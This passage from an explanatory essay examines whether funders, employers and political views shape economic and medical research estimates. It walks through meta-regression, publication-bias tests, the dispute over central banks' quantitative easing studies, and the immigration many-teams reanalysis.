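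An association can also be real but too small to matter much. Suppose estimates by conservative and liberal economists form two bell curves of the same width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. If you picked one estimate from each group at random, the one from the group with the higher average would be larger only about 56 percent of the time. Knowing an author's politics would help very little in predicting any single estimate.

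This skepticism is most persuasive about politics, where the evidence often comes from a few small studies. It is much less persuasive about drug trials, where four reviews that Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite all found a sponsor effect.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation implies for the four questions on which they differ. These are tendencies, and the differences would be less clear if more than one explanation applied.

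| Question | Influence | Selection | Honest disagreement | Weak statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the association exist? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if evidence, methods or mandates differ between the groups | No, or it fades under checking |
| Does it survive when both sides model the same object? | Yes, though it may shrink | No, if sponsors choose projects; yes, if they choose researchers by method | Yes, until the groups share evidence and methods | No stable gap |
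| Do interested forecasts turn out wrong in the interested direction? | Yes | Often, if sponsors pick the most favorable forecast | No particular direction, unless a mandate imposes one | No consistent direction |
| Do results change when the incentive changes? | Yes, for the same author | No for each author, though the mix of authors may change | No, unless evidence or mandate changes too | No |

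A forecast error that suits the forecaster's interests is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. If a government builds only the projects with the lowest cost forecasts, it will tend to pick those whose costs were underestimated, and costs will overrun even if the forecasters were unbiased. The fourth question is useful only if researchers follow the same people over time. When financial analysts can choose which companies to cover, for example, a change in the average forecast for a company may only mean that different analysts now cover it.

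A gap between the average results of sponsored and unsponsored work fits nearly every explanation, and so does a researcher's sincerity. High scores for research quality do not settle much either, since a trial can pass every standard check and still use a favorable comparator.

The social media articles show the same difficulty. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 10 percent of authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of company funding and collaboration. Company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms work. This pattern would appear if companies picked researchers who already blamed users instead of platforms, or if company money gradually changed what researchers chose to study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell which happened. They also can't tell whether company ties help scientists become prominent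 or companies seek out scientists who are already prominent. Because they compared topics and not findings, their data do not show whether researchers with ties reach different answers to the same question.

The order of events can help distinguish influence from selection. If a researcher's results change after the funding starts, that suggests influence, although new evidence may have appeared at the same time. If the funding stops after the results change, as it did for Winkle, that suggests selection.

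## How author and funder effects are measured

Researchers testing the four explanations first need to measure the gap between groups of studies, such as company-funded and independent ones. The simplest method is to count the favorable conclusions in each group. An odds ratio summarizes those counts in a single number, while a meta-regression uses the studies' numerical estimates.

### Counting favorable conclusions

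Suppose a reviewer finds 50 company-funded studies of a drug and 50 independent ones. The conclusions are favorable in 40 of the company-funded studies (80 percent) and 25 of the independent ones (50 percent). The odds of a favorable conclusion are the number of favorable studies divided by the number of unfavorable ones, which is 4 for the company-funded studies (40 ÷ 10) and 1 for the independent ones (25 ÷ 25). Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.

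Medical reviewers often use odds ratios, including in reviews of drug companies' cost-effectiveness models. Logistic regression, the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them and can adjust for other features of the studies. Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. If 80 percent of company-funded studies and 50 percent of other studies are favorable, the odds ratio is 4, but the company-funded studies are only 1.6 times as likely to be favorable.

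Counts and odds ratios ignore the size of each result. A trial of 10,000 patients that finds a trivial but statistically significant benefit may count as favorable, while a trial of 50 patients that finds a large but uncertain benefit may not. Company-funded trials could therefore look more favorable merely because companies can afford larger ones.

### Regressing estimates on their authors

A meta-regression is a regression across many published estimates that relates their size to features of the studies and their authors. The basic equation is:

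estimate = a + b × SE + c × S + d × X + error

SE is the standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically miss the truth by chance. S is 1 if the study has the tie being tested, such as a sponsor or a central-bank author, and 0 if it does not. X stands for other features of the study, such as its country, method or years of data, each with its own coefficient. The error term is what the rest of the equation does not explain.

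The coefficient c is the author or funder effect, which is the gap in estimates between sponsored and independent studies with the same precision and other features. The coefficient d is how much a feature such as the method shifts the estimates, and a is the estimate the equation predicts for a perfectly precise independent study whose other features are all zero.

The coefficient b detects publication bias, which arises when authors and journals are more likely to publish results of a preferred size, sign or significance. Without such a preference, small studies would have larger errors than large ones but would overestimate as often as they underestimate, so b would be near zero. Suppose the true effect is 0.05. A study with a standard error of 0.02 reaches statistical significance with an estimate of about 0.04, but one with a standard error of 0.10 needs an estimate of about 0.20, four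 times the truth. If researchers only publish significant results, the published small studies will be the ones that overestimated most.

Analysts usually give more weight to precise estimates, often in proportion to 1 divided by the squared standard error, so that an estimate with a standard error of 0.02 counts 49 times as much as one with 0.14. They also cluster by study, because 40 estimates that a paper reports from one dataset are not 40 independent pieces of evidence. Clustering usually widens the margin of error.

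Economists often take their meta-analysis methods from guidelines that Stanley and Doucouliagos published in 2012. A 2020 reporting checklist covers how analysts found and excluded studies, how they defined each variable, how they tested for publication bias and whether others can rerun the work. Opatrny, Opatrny and colleagues (2026) follow both in *Optimal Inflation Rate*. They used language models to extract the numbers from the papers, so they also follow forthcoming guidelines for meta-analyses done with AI.

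### A worked example

The table shows six invented studies of the same effect.

| Study | Standard error | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored 1 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Sponsored 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Sponsored 3 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Independent 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Independent 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Independent 3 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The sponsored studies average 0.15 and the independent ones 0.10, a gap of 0.05. Weighting by precision lowers both averages, to about 0.13 and 0.08, but doesn't change the gap. The gap disappears once the regression includes the standard error, because every estimate in the table equals 0.05 plus its own standard error. The regression gives a = 0.05, b = 1 and c = 0.

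The sponsored studies found larger effects only because they were less precise, and imprecise studies found larger effects whether or not they were sponsored. If publication bias explains that pattern, the best estimate of the true effect is 0.05, and even the independent studies overestimated it by a factor of two.

A sponsor might also report more selectively than others do. To test for this, analysts add an interaction, a term that multiplies S by SE, so that the two groups can have different slopes. Suppose the sponsored estimates stay the same but all three independent estimates are 0.05. The slope for independent studies is now 0, the interaction coefficient is 1, and c, here the gap between perfectly precise studies, is still 0. The groups differ because only the sponsored estimates grow as precision falls. If the sponsored estimates were instead 0.03 higher than the independent ones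 at every level of precision, c would be 0.03 and the interaction coefficient would be 0. That would suggest a consistent tilt, for example from a favorable comparator, rather than selective reporting.

Real estimates never fall exactly on a line, so telling these patterns apart takes many more than six studies.

### Testing for publication bias

Analysts often start with a funnel plot, which shows each estimate's size on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Without selective reporting, the points should form a symmetrical upside-down funnel, with the small studies spread widely at the bottom. In *Do Female Directors Raise ESG Ratings?* (2026), a meta-analysis of company ratings on environmental, social and governance issues, negative estimates are slightly scarce and the most precise estimates lie between zero and the average. The Egger test, or funnel-asymmetry test,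 formally checks for asymmetry by testing whether b differs from zero.

Several methods then estimate what the average would be without the bias. The precision-effect test uses the value of a from the equation. A variant replaces the standard error with its square, and another method averages only well-powered studies, which are large enough to have had a good chance of detecting the effect. *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive despite ninety years of technological change* (2026) reports an average short-run price elasticity of electricity use of −0.27 in the literature it covers. The precision-effect test reduces this to −0.16, the variant to −0.23 and the average of well-powered studies to −0.11, so the corrected estimates differ by a factor of up to about two.

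The caliper test checks whether estimates bunch just above the threshold for statistical significance. If researchers adjust their analyses until they reach significance, more results should fall just above the threshold than just below it. In the electricity study, about half of the results near the threshold fell on each side. The study concluded that researchers had favored larger estimates in general and had not pushed results over the threshold.

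None of these tests proves that anyone withheld a result. According to *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024), small studies may find larger effects because they treated different people or used different methods, so many researchers call this pattern "small-study effects". Authors can also choose a method that makes their standard errors too small, so that a poor estimate looks precise. A newer method guards against this by relying on each study's sample size.

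### Where the regression can mislead

Adding more control variables to a meta-regression can hide the effect the analyst is trying to measure. In the earlier example, a new drug beats a sugar pill by 20 points and an older drug by 2. Eight of ten sponsored trials compare the new drug with the sugar pill, as do two of ten independent trials, and the rest compare it with the older drug. The sponsored trials average 16.4 points and the independent ones 5.6. If the analyst controls for the comparator, this gap of 10.8 points falls to zero.

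Both results are correct. The controlled result shows that sponsors did not get different answers from the same kind of trial, and the uncontrolled result shows that they more often ran the kind of trial that favors the drug. It is safer to report both, because an analyst who reports only the controlled result will miss the sponsors' influence if they chose to test the drug against a placebo to make it look good.

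Leaving out a control for something the author did not choose can be just as misleading. Opatrny and colleagues studied estimates of the best long-run inflation rate for an economy. The average estimate fell from about 3 percent in papers from the mid-1990s to near zero in papers published after 2003. Without a control for publication date, a group of authors who wrote mostly in the 1990s would seem to prefer higher inflation. The same variable can raise both problems, because authors choose which policy episode to study but not when it happened.

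Outliers can change a result. One paper on optimal inflation contained an estimate of 400 percent a year. The average estimate was 2.6 percent in the raw data and 1.0 percent after the analysts capped the top and bottom 1 percent of values.

There are often far fewer independent authors than estimates. A few people may write most of the papers on one side, and the result then depends on them. In the immigration experiment, for example, errors in the data for four teams strongly affected the result.

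Finally, analysts can choose among many moderators, the study features that might explain why estimates differ. Opatrny and colleagues had 77, which can be combined into about 150 billion trillion different regressions. An analyst could run a few hundred and report one that shows a sponsor effect or one that doesn't.

One method, Bayesian model averaging, weights each regression by its probability given the data and the analyst's starting assumptions. With only two moderators, the sponsor and the decade, there are four possible regressions. Suppose the one with both has a probability of 40 percent, the one with only the sponsor 30 percent, the one with only the decade 20 percent and the one with neither 10 percent. The sponsor's "posterior inclusion probability" is then 70 percent, the combined probability of the regressions that include it. If the sponsor's coefficient is 0.04 in the regression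 with both moderators and 0.02 in the one with the sponsor alone, its averaged effect is 0.022 (0.4 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.02).

Analysts commonly call a moderator robust if its inclusion probability is above 50 percent. The method removes much of the temptation to pick a convenient regression, but it cannot show whether a design choice is an innocent difference between studies or a sponsor's way of getting the result it wants.

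### Central bankers on their own policy

When short-term interest rates are close to zero, central banks can try to stimulate the economy by buying large quantities of bonds, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). Central banks themselves produce much of the research on whether it works. In *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021) compared central banks' findings with those of academics, using 54 studies of the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. About 60 percent of the studies' 116 authors worked mainly for a central bank.

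To compare programs of different sizes, "Fifty Shades of QE" scaled each estimate to bond purchases worth 1 percent of a country's yearly output. Papers with at least one central-bank author reported that such purchases raised output by 0.28 percent at the peak, on average, and prices by 0.24 percent. Papers without one reported 0.11 and 0.05 percent. The regressions compared papers written entirely by central bankers with those written entirely by academics, controlling for the country, the number of authors and their experience. The gap was 0.15 percentage points for output (p = 0.05) and 0.20 for prices (p = 0.004).

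Every central-bank paper reported a statistically significant effect on output, while only half of the academic papers did. This comparison has no finite odds ratio, because calculating one would mean dividing by the number of central-bank papers without a significant effect, which is zero. The sample is also small, since the published averages imply that only about ten of the 41 estimates in this comparison came from papers without a central banker.

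The regressions leave out the standard error, so they cannot show whether the gap comes from a difference in selective reporting. Fabo and colleagues were more careful about design choices. They kept the type of model out of their main regressions because authors might choose it strategically. Papers by central bankers were about 32 percentage points more likely to use models that simulate an economy from assumptions about households and firms, and less likely to use models that extract patterns from past data. Adding the type of model as a check left the gap positive in all 36 versions of the analysis and widened it in 27. Controlling for the particular bond-buying program weakened the evidence more. The gap stayed positive in every version, but the number of versions with a significant result at the 5 percent level fell from 25 to 17.

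### Promotions and management review

Fabo and his coauthors then looked for a motive in central bankers' careers. They ranked job titles on a six-point scale and followed 33 author-paper pairs until the author's next recorded career update. Nineteen pairs ended in a promotion, four in a demotion and ten with no change in rank. A one-standard-deviation increase in the estimated effect on output was associated with an improvement of about half a rank, such as half the step from economist to senior economist.

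The link was similar when they controlled for whether a journal had published the paper, but it disappeared when they included authors with no update within five years. They explain that these authors may have out-of-date online profiles. Promotions also had no significant link to estimated effects on inflation, although the gap between central bankers and academics was clearer for inflation than for output. If banks rewarded researchers for making the policy look good, one would expect promotions to be linked to estimates of both output and inflation.

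The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, is a useful comparison because its leaders publicly criticized the policy. Its researchers estimated a peak effect on output 0.88 percentage points lower than academics did, while researchers at other euro-area central banks estimated one 0.44 points higher. This fits the idea that researchers follow their managers' views, and it is hard to explain if central bankers are just better informed. But only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output.

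Fabo and colleagues also surveyed heads of research at 54 central banks and received 24 replies. Managers sometimes or often assigned research topics in 17 of the banks. Managers reviewed every paper before release in nine, and the bank's board was at least sometimes involved in approving papers in eight. Managers may be using these powers only to improve the work, and most of the banks that replied were not the ones whose researchers wrote the papers in the sample.

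The authors say their evidence is inconclusive. People who believe in the power of central banks may choose to work for them, which would produce the same gap. The authors also tested whether central bankers were more optimistic about their own bank's program than about others and found no evidence that they were, though few papers covered more than one program.

### The dispute over outliers

Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek wrote several of the papers in the sample, including one they wrote together while working at the Bank of England. They objected that a few extreme estimates had produced the gap. Ordinary least squares, the usual regression method, finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared distances to the data points, so an estimate ten times as far from the line as another counts a hundred times as much. In *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, Weale and Wieladek (2023) report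 that the large outliers all came from papers with a high share of central-bank authors.

Suppose five central-bank papers estimate effects of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 1.30, and five academic papers estimate 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. The gap between the averages is 0.25, but the gap between the medians, the middle values, is only 0.05. Median regression also compares medians, and other "robust" regressions further reduce the influence of extreme points.

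The table gives the estimated gap, in percentage points, between central bankers and academics for purchases worth 1 percent of output, using the simplest version of each regression.

| Method | Peak effect on output | Peak effect on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.16 (p = 0.02) | 0.20 (p = 0.01) |
| Median regression | 0.06 (p = 0.32) | 0.10 (p = 0.10) |
| Robust regression | 0.02 (p = 0.66) | 0.06 (p = 0.16) |

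Weale and Wieladek conclude that in most versions they cannot reject the hypothesis that the two groups report the same effects. They also say the findings about careers and about central bankers' more positive language hold up.

Replying in *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) point out that least squares does not require normally distributed errors and that they had calculated significance with a method suited to small samples. They see no reason to give the outliers less weight, since these came from competent studies, many in respected journals, and they add that a scientist studying earthquakes would not play down the big ones. Two of the five papers with the largest effects on output had 741 and 316 citations, and central bankers had cited several of the outlying papers in speeches.

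They also estimated the gap at many points in the distribution of estimates. It was positive at every point, though mostly not statistically significant. For a whole program's peak effect on output, the gap was 0.77 percentage points near the bottom and 1.87 near the top.

Both sides therefore agree that the gap is largest among the highest estimates, but they differ over whether those estimates should count in full. The median is the better measure of whether a typical central-bank paper differs from a typical academic one, and the evidence for such a difference is weak. Testing whether central banks produce more of the very optimistic papers requires keeping the outliers. Citation counts do not help show that the high estimates are right, since central bankers might cite a paper in speeches because it makes their policy look effective.

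### Other tests of central-bank authorship

Two later meta-analyses looked for similar gaps in neighboring fields and did not find central bankers favoring their own institutions. *The overstated effects of conventional monetary policy on output and prices* (Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues, 2025) covers 409 studies of what happens when a central bank raises interest rates. Their summary of the work, *Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation than conventional wisdom suggests*, reports that studies with central-bank authors found similar average effects to the rest, in contrast to the research on bond buying.

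They did find strong publication bias in the literature as a whole. On a simple average of the estimates, raising rates by one percentage point eventually lowers prices by about 0.75 percent, but correcting for the bias reduces this to about 0.15 percent. Studies in leading journals tended to show larger effects and more bias. A literature can overstate an effect several times over even when its authors' employers make no difference, because researchers prefer the result that theory predicts wherever they work.

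Opatrny and colleagues compare 777 estimates of optimal inflation from 116 papers. In a simple comparison, central-bank authors put the best rate at 0.57 percent and university authors at 0.54, which is no real difference. After Bayesian model averaging accounts for how the papers built their models, central-bank authors' estimates are 0.74 percentage points lower than university authors', with an inclusion probability of 89 percent. Opatrny and colleagues treat this adjusted gap as the true affiliation effect and note that it runs against the idea that central bankers argue for their own inflation target, which at many central banks is 2 percent.

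The change from no gap to a negative one suggests that central-bank authors more often used models that yield a higher best inflation rate. If they chose those models partly because the answers suited their employers, the adjustment removes the influence the analysts are trying to detect, and the simple comparison is the better guide. Neither figure shows central bankers recommending more inflation than academics do. Not all the adjusted figures are stable. Papers written jointly by central-bank and university authors came out 0.70 points higher than university papers, but the inclusion probability for that gap fell from 81 to 16 percent when the analysts left out their measure of how widely each paper's estimates varied.

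They had to use that measure in place of standard errors because most of the papers calculate the best inflation rate from assumed values rather than estimating it from a sample. Only 16 of the 777 estimates, from three papers, had a genuine standard error, so the data cannot show whether central bankers report their results more selectively than academics do.

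## Do economists' politics predict their estimates?

Anyone can look up which economists work for a central bank, but few economists publish their political views. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates many of the profession's working papers, does not let authors explicitly endorse a policy in them. Researchers studying whether politics shapes estimates therefore have to ask economists about their politics or infer it from other evidence.

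### Values, parameters and policies

In a survey published in 1998, Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba asked labor and public finance economists at 40 leading US universities about the policies they supported, their values and their beliefs about economic parameters. They reported a "strong correlation between economists' positions and their values", and found that positions correlated more closely with values than with beliefs about parameters. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, call this survey the best of the earlier evidence, although only about half of the economists replied.

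The survey shows one way economists can disagree without distorting their estimates. Two economists may agree that a higher tax on top earners would raise $10 billion a year and discourage some work, yet one supports the tax because she cares more about equality and the other opposes it because he cares more about growth. The survey did not test whether values also change the estimates economists publish.

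Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl (2013) tested whether prominent economists split into rival camps. The University of Chicago's business school regularly asks a panel of them whether they agree with statements about taxes, minimum wages and other policies. Gordon and Dahl identified the questions on which an economist's answer implied either trust in markets or concern about market failure. They found no evidence that the panel divided into conservatives and liberals.

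Jelveh and colleagues reached a different conclusion using the same panel's answers. On their own measure of politics, which covered 39 of the panelists, those further to the right gave the conservative answer more often. The same was true among the 20 panelists whose politics they knew from donations or petitions. Both conclusions could be right, because people can lean left or right by degrees without forming two camps. But the panelists were giving opinions, and an economist's opinion on the minimum wage may be a poor guide to the estimates in her papers.

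### Inferring politics from economists' writing

To study published estimates, Jelveh and colleagues needed to know the politics of many more economists. They matched about 53,000 members of the American Economic Association with public records of campaign donations and with 35 petitions signed mainly by economists, such as those for and against government stimulus after the 2008 financial crisis. They classed an economist as left-leaning if she gave more often to Democrats and signed more left-leaning petitions. If she had only donated or only signed petitions, they used that evidence alone, and if her donations and petitions conflicted, they treated her politics as unknown. Such conflicts were rare. Of the 238 economists with both kinds of evidence, 164 leaned left on both and 73 leaned right on both.

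This gave them 2,471 economists with known politics whose work appeared in a collection of about 80,000 articles and working papers. They trained a program on these economists to predict politics from the phrases in their papers, then applied it to the other economists in the collection.

The phrases that best predicted economists' politics mostly reflect what they study. "Child care" and "minimum wage" pointed to a left-leaning author, while "stock return" and "rent seeking" (pursuing wealth through political favors) pointed to a right-leaning one. Labor economists are more liberal than average and finance specialists more conservative, so a program might learn only to recognize fields. Jelveh and colleagues therefore made separate predictions within each topic and combined them. "Transaction cost" pointed right in papers on labor discrimination and left in papers on macroeconomic policy.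 Of the phrases that were informative in more than one topic, 32 percent pointed left in one and right in another.

In tests on randomly chosen pairs of economists it had not seen, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, the program placed the right-leaning one further to the right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its scores, which run from −1 (left) to 1 (right), are therefore noisy. Random noise usually makes a real link look weaker than it is.

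### Comparing politics with 237 estimates

Jelveh and colleagues then turned to published meta-analyses of politically important parameters: the benefits of job training, the effect of pay on how much people work, the effect of minimum wages on jobs, the effect of unions on productivity, and the share of the gender pay gap that other factors cannot explain. They used the survey by Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba to decide whether a higher value of each parameter favored the liberal or the conservative side. A large gain from job training, for example, supports a liberal policy. They flipped signs where needed so that a higher number was always more conservative.

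They averaged the estimates within each paper, which left 237 to compare. They ranked each average within its own literature, from 0 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative, and compared the rank with the average politics score of the paper's authors. The politics scores came from those authors' earlier papers.

In the main version, a one-point increase in the politics score went with an increase of 0.21 in rank. The most left-wing and most right-wing authors in the sample were 1.22 points apart, so the predicted difference between them is about a quarter of the ranking, or roughly the difference between 40th and 66th place out of 100. When the program sorted papers into topics by the standard subject codes of economics, the slope fell to 0.16 and was no longer statistically significant, although the text describes all these results as significant. The authors' politics and the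 literature they worked in together explained only about 9 percent of the variation in rank.

### From an elasticity to a tax rate

To show what such a difference could mean for policy, Jelveh and colleagues used a formula for the best tax rate on the highest incomes:

top tax rate = 1 / (1 + 1.5 × elasticity)

The elasticity measures the percentage by which top earners' taxable income rises when the share they keep of each extra dollar rises by one percent. The number 1.5 describes how income is spread among the very rich. The formula assumes that the government puts no value on an extra dollar of income for a top earner, so the best tax rate is the one that raises the most revenue. That rate is lower if rich people respond strongly to taxes.

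The average elasticity in the literature they used is 0.31, which gives a rate of 68 percent (1 ÷ 1.465). The authors' politics scores run from −0.55 to 0.09 and average −0.26, somewhat left of center. Jelveh and colleagues estimate that each point on the scale raises the elasticity by 0.367. The predicted elasticity is therefore about 0.20 for the most left-wing authors (0.31 − 0.367 × 0.29) and about 0.44 for the most right-wing authors (0.31 + 0.367 × 0.35).

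| Authors | Politics score | Predicted elasticity | Top tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest left possible | −1 | 0.04 | 95% |
| Furthest left in the sample | −0.55 | 0.20 | 77% |
| Average | −0.26 | 0.31 | 68% |
| Furthest right in the sample | 0.09 | 0.44 | 60% |
| Furthest right possible | 1 | 0.77 | 46% |

The top and bottom rows extend the line well beyond the scores of anyone who worked on this question, so the range from 77 to 60 percent is more useful. The main results, which pool all the literatures, have a comparable slope of 0.279, and using it would narrow that range to about 74 to 62 percent. Pooling assumes that politics shifts estimates of taxable income as much as it shifts estimates of, for example, the effect of unions.

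### Checks on the result

If politics drives the pattern, it should disappear for parameters that neither side cares about. Jelveh and colleagues ran the same analysis on 262 estimates of such parameters, including how quickly poor countries catch up with rich ones and the value of a recreational area. The slope was almost zero (−0.012).

This placebo test is encouraging but not decisive. Its margin of error includes a slope of 0.18, close to the 0.21 for the political parameters, and by a rough calculation the difference between the two estimated slopes is just short of statistically significant. The list of neutral parameters is also debatable, because it includes how much employers cut hiring when wages rise, which Jelveh and colleagues mention as a guide to the costs of a minimum wage.

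They also ran a specification curve, which repeats an analysis under every combination of a set of reasonable choices. Nine versions of the regression, six measures of politics, three ways of scoring the estimates and two ways of weighting them gave 324 specifications. The slope was positive in 93 percent of these, meaning more conservative authors reported more conservative estimates. It was positive and statistically significant in 29 percent. If politics and estimates were unrelated, about half of the slopes would be positive and 2 or 3 percent would be positive and significant.

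The 324 results all come from the same data, so they tend to agree with each other whether or not the link is real. To allow for this, Jelveh and colleagues shuffled the politics scores 100 times and recalculated the whole curve each time. Fewer than 1 percent of the shuffled datasets looked as favorable as the real one. Shuffling also separates papers by the same authors, which may make the test somewhat easier to pass. The 29 percent figure is also a reason for caution, since someone who ran only one of these reasonable analyses would probably have found nothing significant.

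The evidence is weakest for economists whose politics are known directly. Only 46 estimates had such authors, or 31 according to the text. Among these estimates, a change from entirely left-leaning to entirely right-leaning authors was associated with an increase of about 0.21 in rank. That is close to the result for the predicted scores but not statistically significant.

A later passage wrongly calls it significant, and the error matters because the passage answers a serious objection. An economist whose results favor a policy may adopt the vocabulary of its supporters, in which case the program would be detecting her findings and not her politics. Jelveh and colleagues reply that the link holds for observed donations and petitions, which do not depend on vocabulary. That reply is much weaker without a significant result. Basing the scores on earlier papers partly addresses the objection,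 but an economist's earlier papers often cover the same subject and reach similar conclusions.

Jelveh and colleagues tested whether findings had shaped politics, instead of the reverse, by predicting each author's politics from only the first half of their papers. The slope fell to 0.17 but stayed significant. Predictions from the first and second halves of a career were very similar, so few economists seem to have changed their politics in response to their results.

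Even if economists' political views precede their findings, those views may affect which methods they learn rather than how they apply them. Only the research on labor supply used enough different methods to check this, and it included too few papers to give a clear answer. Jelveh and colleagues tentatively favor the explanation that political preferences lead to particular findings, "consciously or not", but do not claim to have shown causation.

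### Seventy-one teams with the same data

The immigration experiment reduced this problem by giving every team the same question and data. Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and others (2022) asked 158 researchers in 71 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. Before the analysis, the researchers said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Each team first reproduced a study of 17 countries that had found no effect. It then used surveys about whether governments should provide jobs, health care, housing and other support to build the models it thought best.

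The teams produced 1,253 estimates of how support changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The 10th percentile was a fall of 7.1 points, and the 90th was a rise of 5.2. Breznau and his colleagues concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences.

In January 2026, Borjas and Breznau argued that the first analysis had controlled for the teams' design choices, which can hide an effect of politics that works through those choices. Breznau at first doubted that there was a correlation with politics, according to PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results*.

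They classified 31 teams as pro-immigration because more than half of their members held strongly favorable views. Nine were anti-immigration, which generally required only one member with strongly restrictive views, and the other 31 were moderate. The raw differences were small. On average, pro-immigration teams found that an extra percentage point of immigrants raised support for social programs by 1.4 points, while anti-immigration teams found that it lowered support by 1.9. After controls for the teams' disciplines, skills, experience and size, the gap grew from 3.3 to 8.5 percentage points (p = 0.008).

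Borjas and Breznau attributed most of this gap to five design decisions, including whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or by the number arriving. The teams used 58 combinations of these decisions. Borjas and Breznau scored each combination by the average estimate it had produced, then showed that anti-immigration teams tended to choose combinations with low scores. This result is partly circular, because when only one team used a combination, the combination's score is that team's own average.

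Other participants rated the quality of the teams' methods without knowing whose they were. They gave the moderate teams the highest ratings and the pro-immigration teams the lowest. Borjas and Breznau see this as a sign that strong views lower research quality, but they acknowledge that an unusual method may be closer to the truth.

### Why the discipline controls matter

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, show where the large gap comes from. With no controls, and with weights that keep teams with many models from dominating, the gap is 0.05 and not significant. Controlling only for the teams' academic disciplines doubles it to 0.10.

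Statisticians call this suppression, where a link appears or strengthens only after the analyst controls for something else. It can be legitimate. Suppose eight teams study the same question and produce the following estimates.

| Discipline | Pro-immigration teams | Anti-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|
| Sociology | Three teams, each finding 2 | One team, finding 0 |
| Political science | One team, finding 6 | Three teams, each finding 4 |
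| Average of all teams | 3 | 3 |

The overall averages are equal, but within each discipline the pro-immigration teams find 2 more than the others. The raw comparison hides this gap because sociologists here are more often pro-immigration and also use methods that produce lower estimates. If their training explains the lower estimates, controlling for discipline gives the better answer. Borjas and Breznau similarly argue that training may affect both researchers' politics and their methods. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl respond that suppression, where a control variable reveals a hidden effect, is rare and often a sign of a badly specified model. They add that Borjas and Breznau never explain why disciplines should hide the effect of politics in this case.

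We can now add a ninth team, made up of psychologists who favor immigration, that finds −6. If psychology has its own category, the regression sets that category's value to fit the team exactly. With no other psychology team for comparison, the team doesn't affect the estimated gap, which stays at 2. If the analyst groups the psychologists with the sociologists, the gap falls to about 1.

A category with only one member (a singleton) removes that member from the comparison, even though the member still appears in the dataset. The coding that Auspurg and Brüderl objected to had in this way dropped four teams, whose 80 estimates ran against the hypothesis.

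Researchers also disagree about how to weight the estimates. The median team reported 12 models, and a tenth of the teams reported 36 or more. If every estimate counts equally, a team with 36 models has 12 times the influence of a team with three. Borjas and Breznau gave each team the same total weight, which makes sense if the question is how teams differ. Meta-analysts often give more weight to precise estimates instead. Auspurg and Brüderl point out that Borjas and Breznau used different weights and a different outcome measure from the 2022 study, which Breznau co-wrote, and that the association with politics disappears under the 2022 choices.

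Each side also ran many alternative analyses. Borjas and Breznau found a significant effect of politics in 88 percent of 883 models, using a lenient 10 percent threshold. Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant effect in 81 of 84. Both sides tried several ways of coding the disciplines, and Auspurg and Brüderl also ran models unweighted and weighted by precision. Neither total settles the question, because they cover different sets of alternatives and each shows only whether a result is robust to the choices its authors decided to vary.

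### The reply

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, conclude that nothing in the comment warrants a correction and call the claim of a coding error "simply false". They note that their original paper had already acknowledged the small sample. Their supplement also gives them some support, because they had tried other ways of coding discipline. Using only the lead author's discipline gave a gap of 0.068, and using a separate category for each combination of disciplines gave 0.080, both significant. The second check is not very reassuring, though, because it spreads 71 teams over 28 categories and so probably leaves more teams alone in a category.

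In another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) accuse the critics of bias. They say that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile. That record could mean that Auspurg and Brüderl look for fragility until they find it, or that they choose studies that already look doubtful. Neither possibility affects whether the four teams should count.

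Whether the coding was an error or a choice, the result loses its significance when four of 71 teams enter the comparison, so it is too fragile to establish that politics shaped the estimates. But the experiment does not rule out an influence either. The unadjusted gap of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the data are compatible with no gap and with one larger than 0.085. With only nine anti-immigration teams, the study could reliably detect a gap only if it was about as large as the one Borjas and Breznau reported.

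It is also unclear which result each political side would prefer. A commenter on the blog post points out that some libertarians favor immigration partly because it might weaken support for social programs, while many academics on the left hope for the opposite. The participants' expectations add to this doubt, because they were almost unrelated to their views on immigration (a correlation of −0.08). Just over half of the participants expected immigration to reduce support somewhat. Participants' expectations had no significant effect on their results.

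The stakes were also low, since the teams were not writing their own papers or advising a government. Borjas and Breznau think this makes the finding more worrying, because bias appeared even though the teams had little to gain. With stakes this low, a null result would not rule out bias in a heated debate over tax policy.

### A null result from psychology

Psychologists have tested a related idea, that a mostly liberal field is too lenient toward findings that liberals like. If so, those findings should hold up less well when other researchers repeat the studies. Reinero, Wills and colleagues (2020) examined 194 psychology articles whose studies others had tried to replicate. Raters from across the political spectrum judged whether each article's abstract leaned liberal or conservative. The direction of the lean did not predict whether the study replicated.

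This counts against a strong version of the view that politics lets bad liberal research through. But Reinero and colleagues measured the slant of the findings, not the authors' politics, and many of the studies had little political content. A study with a slanted question or measure can also replicate and still mislead, because the replication reuses them.

### What would settle the question

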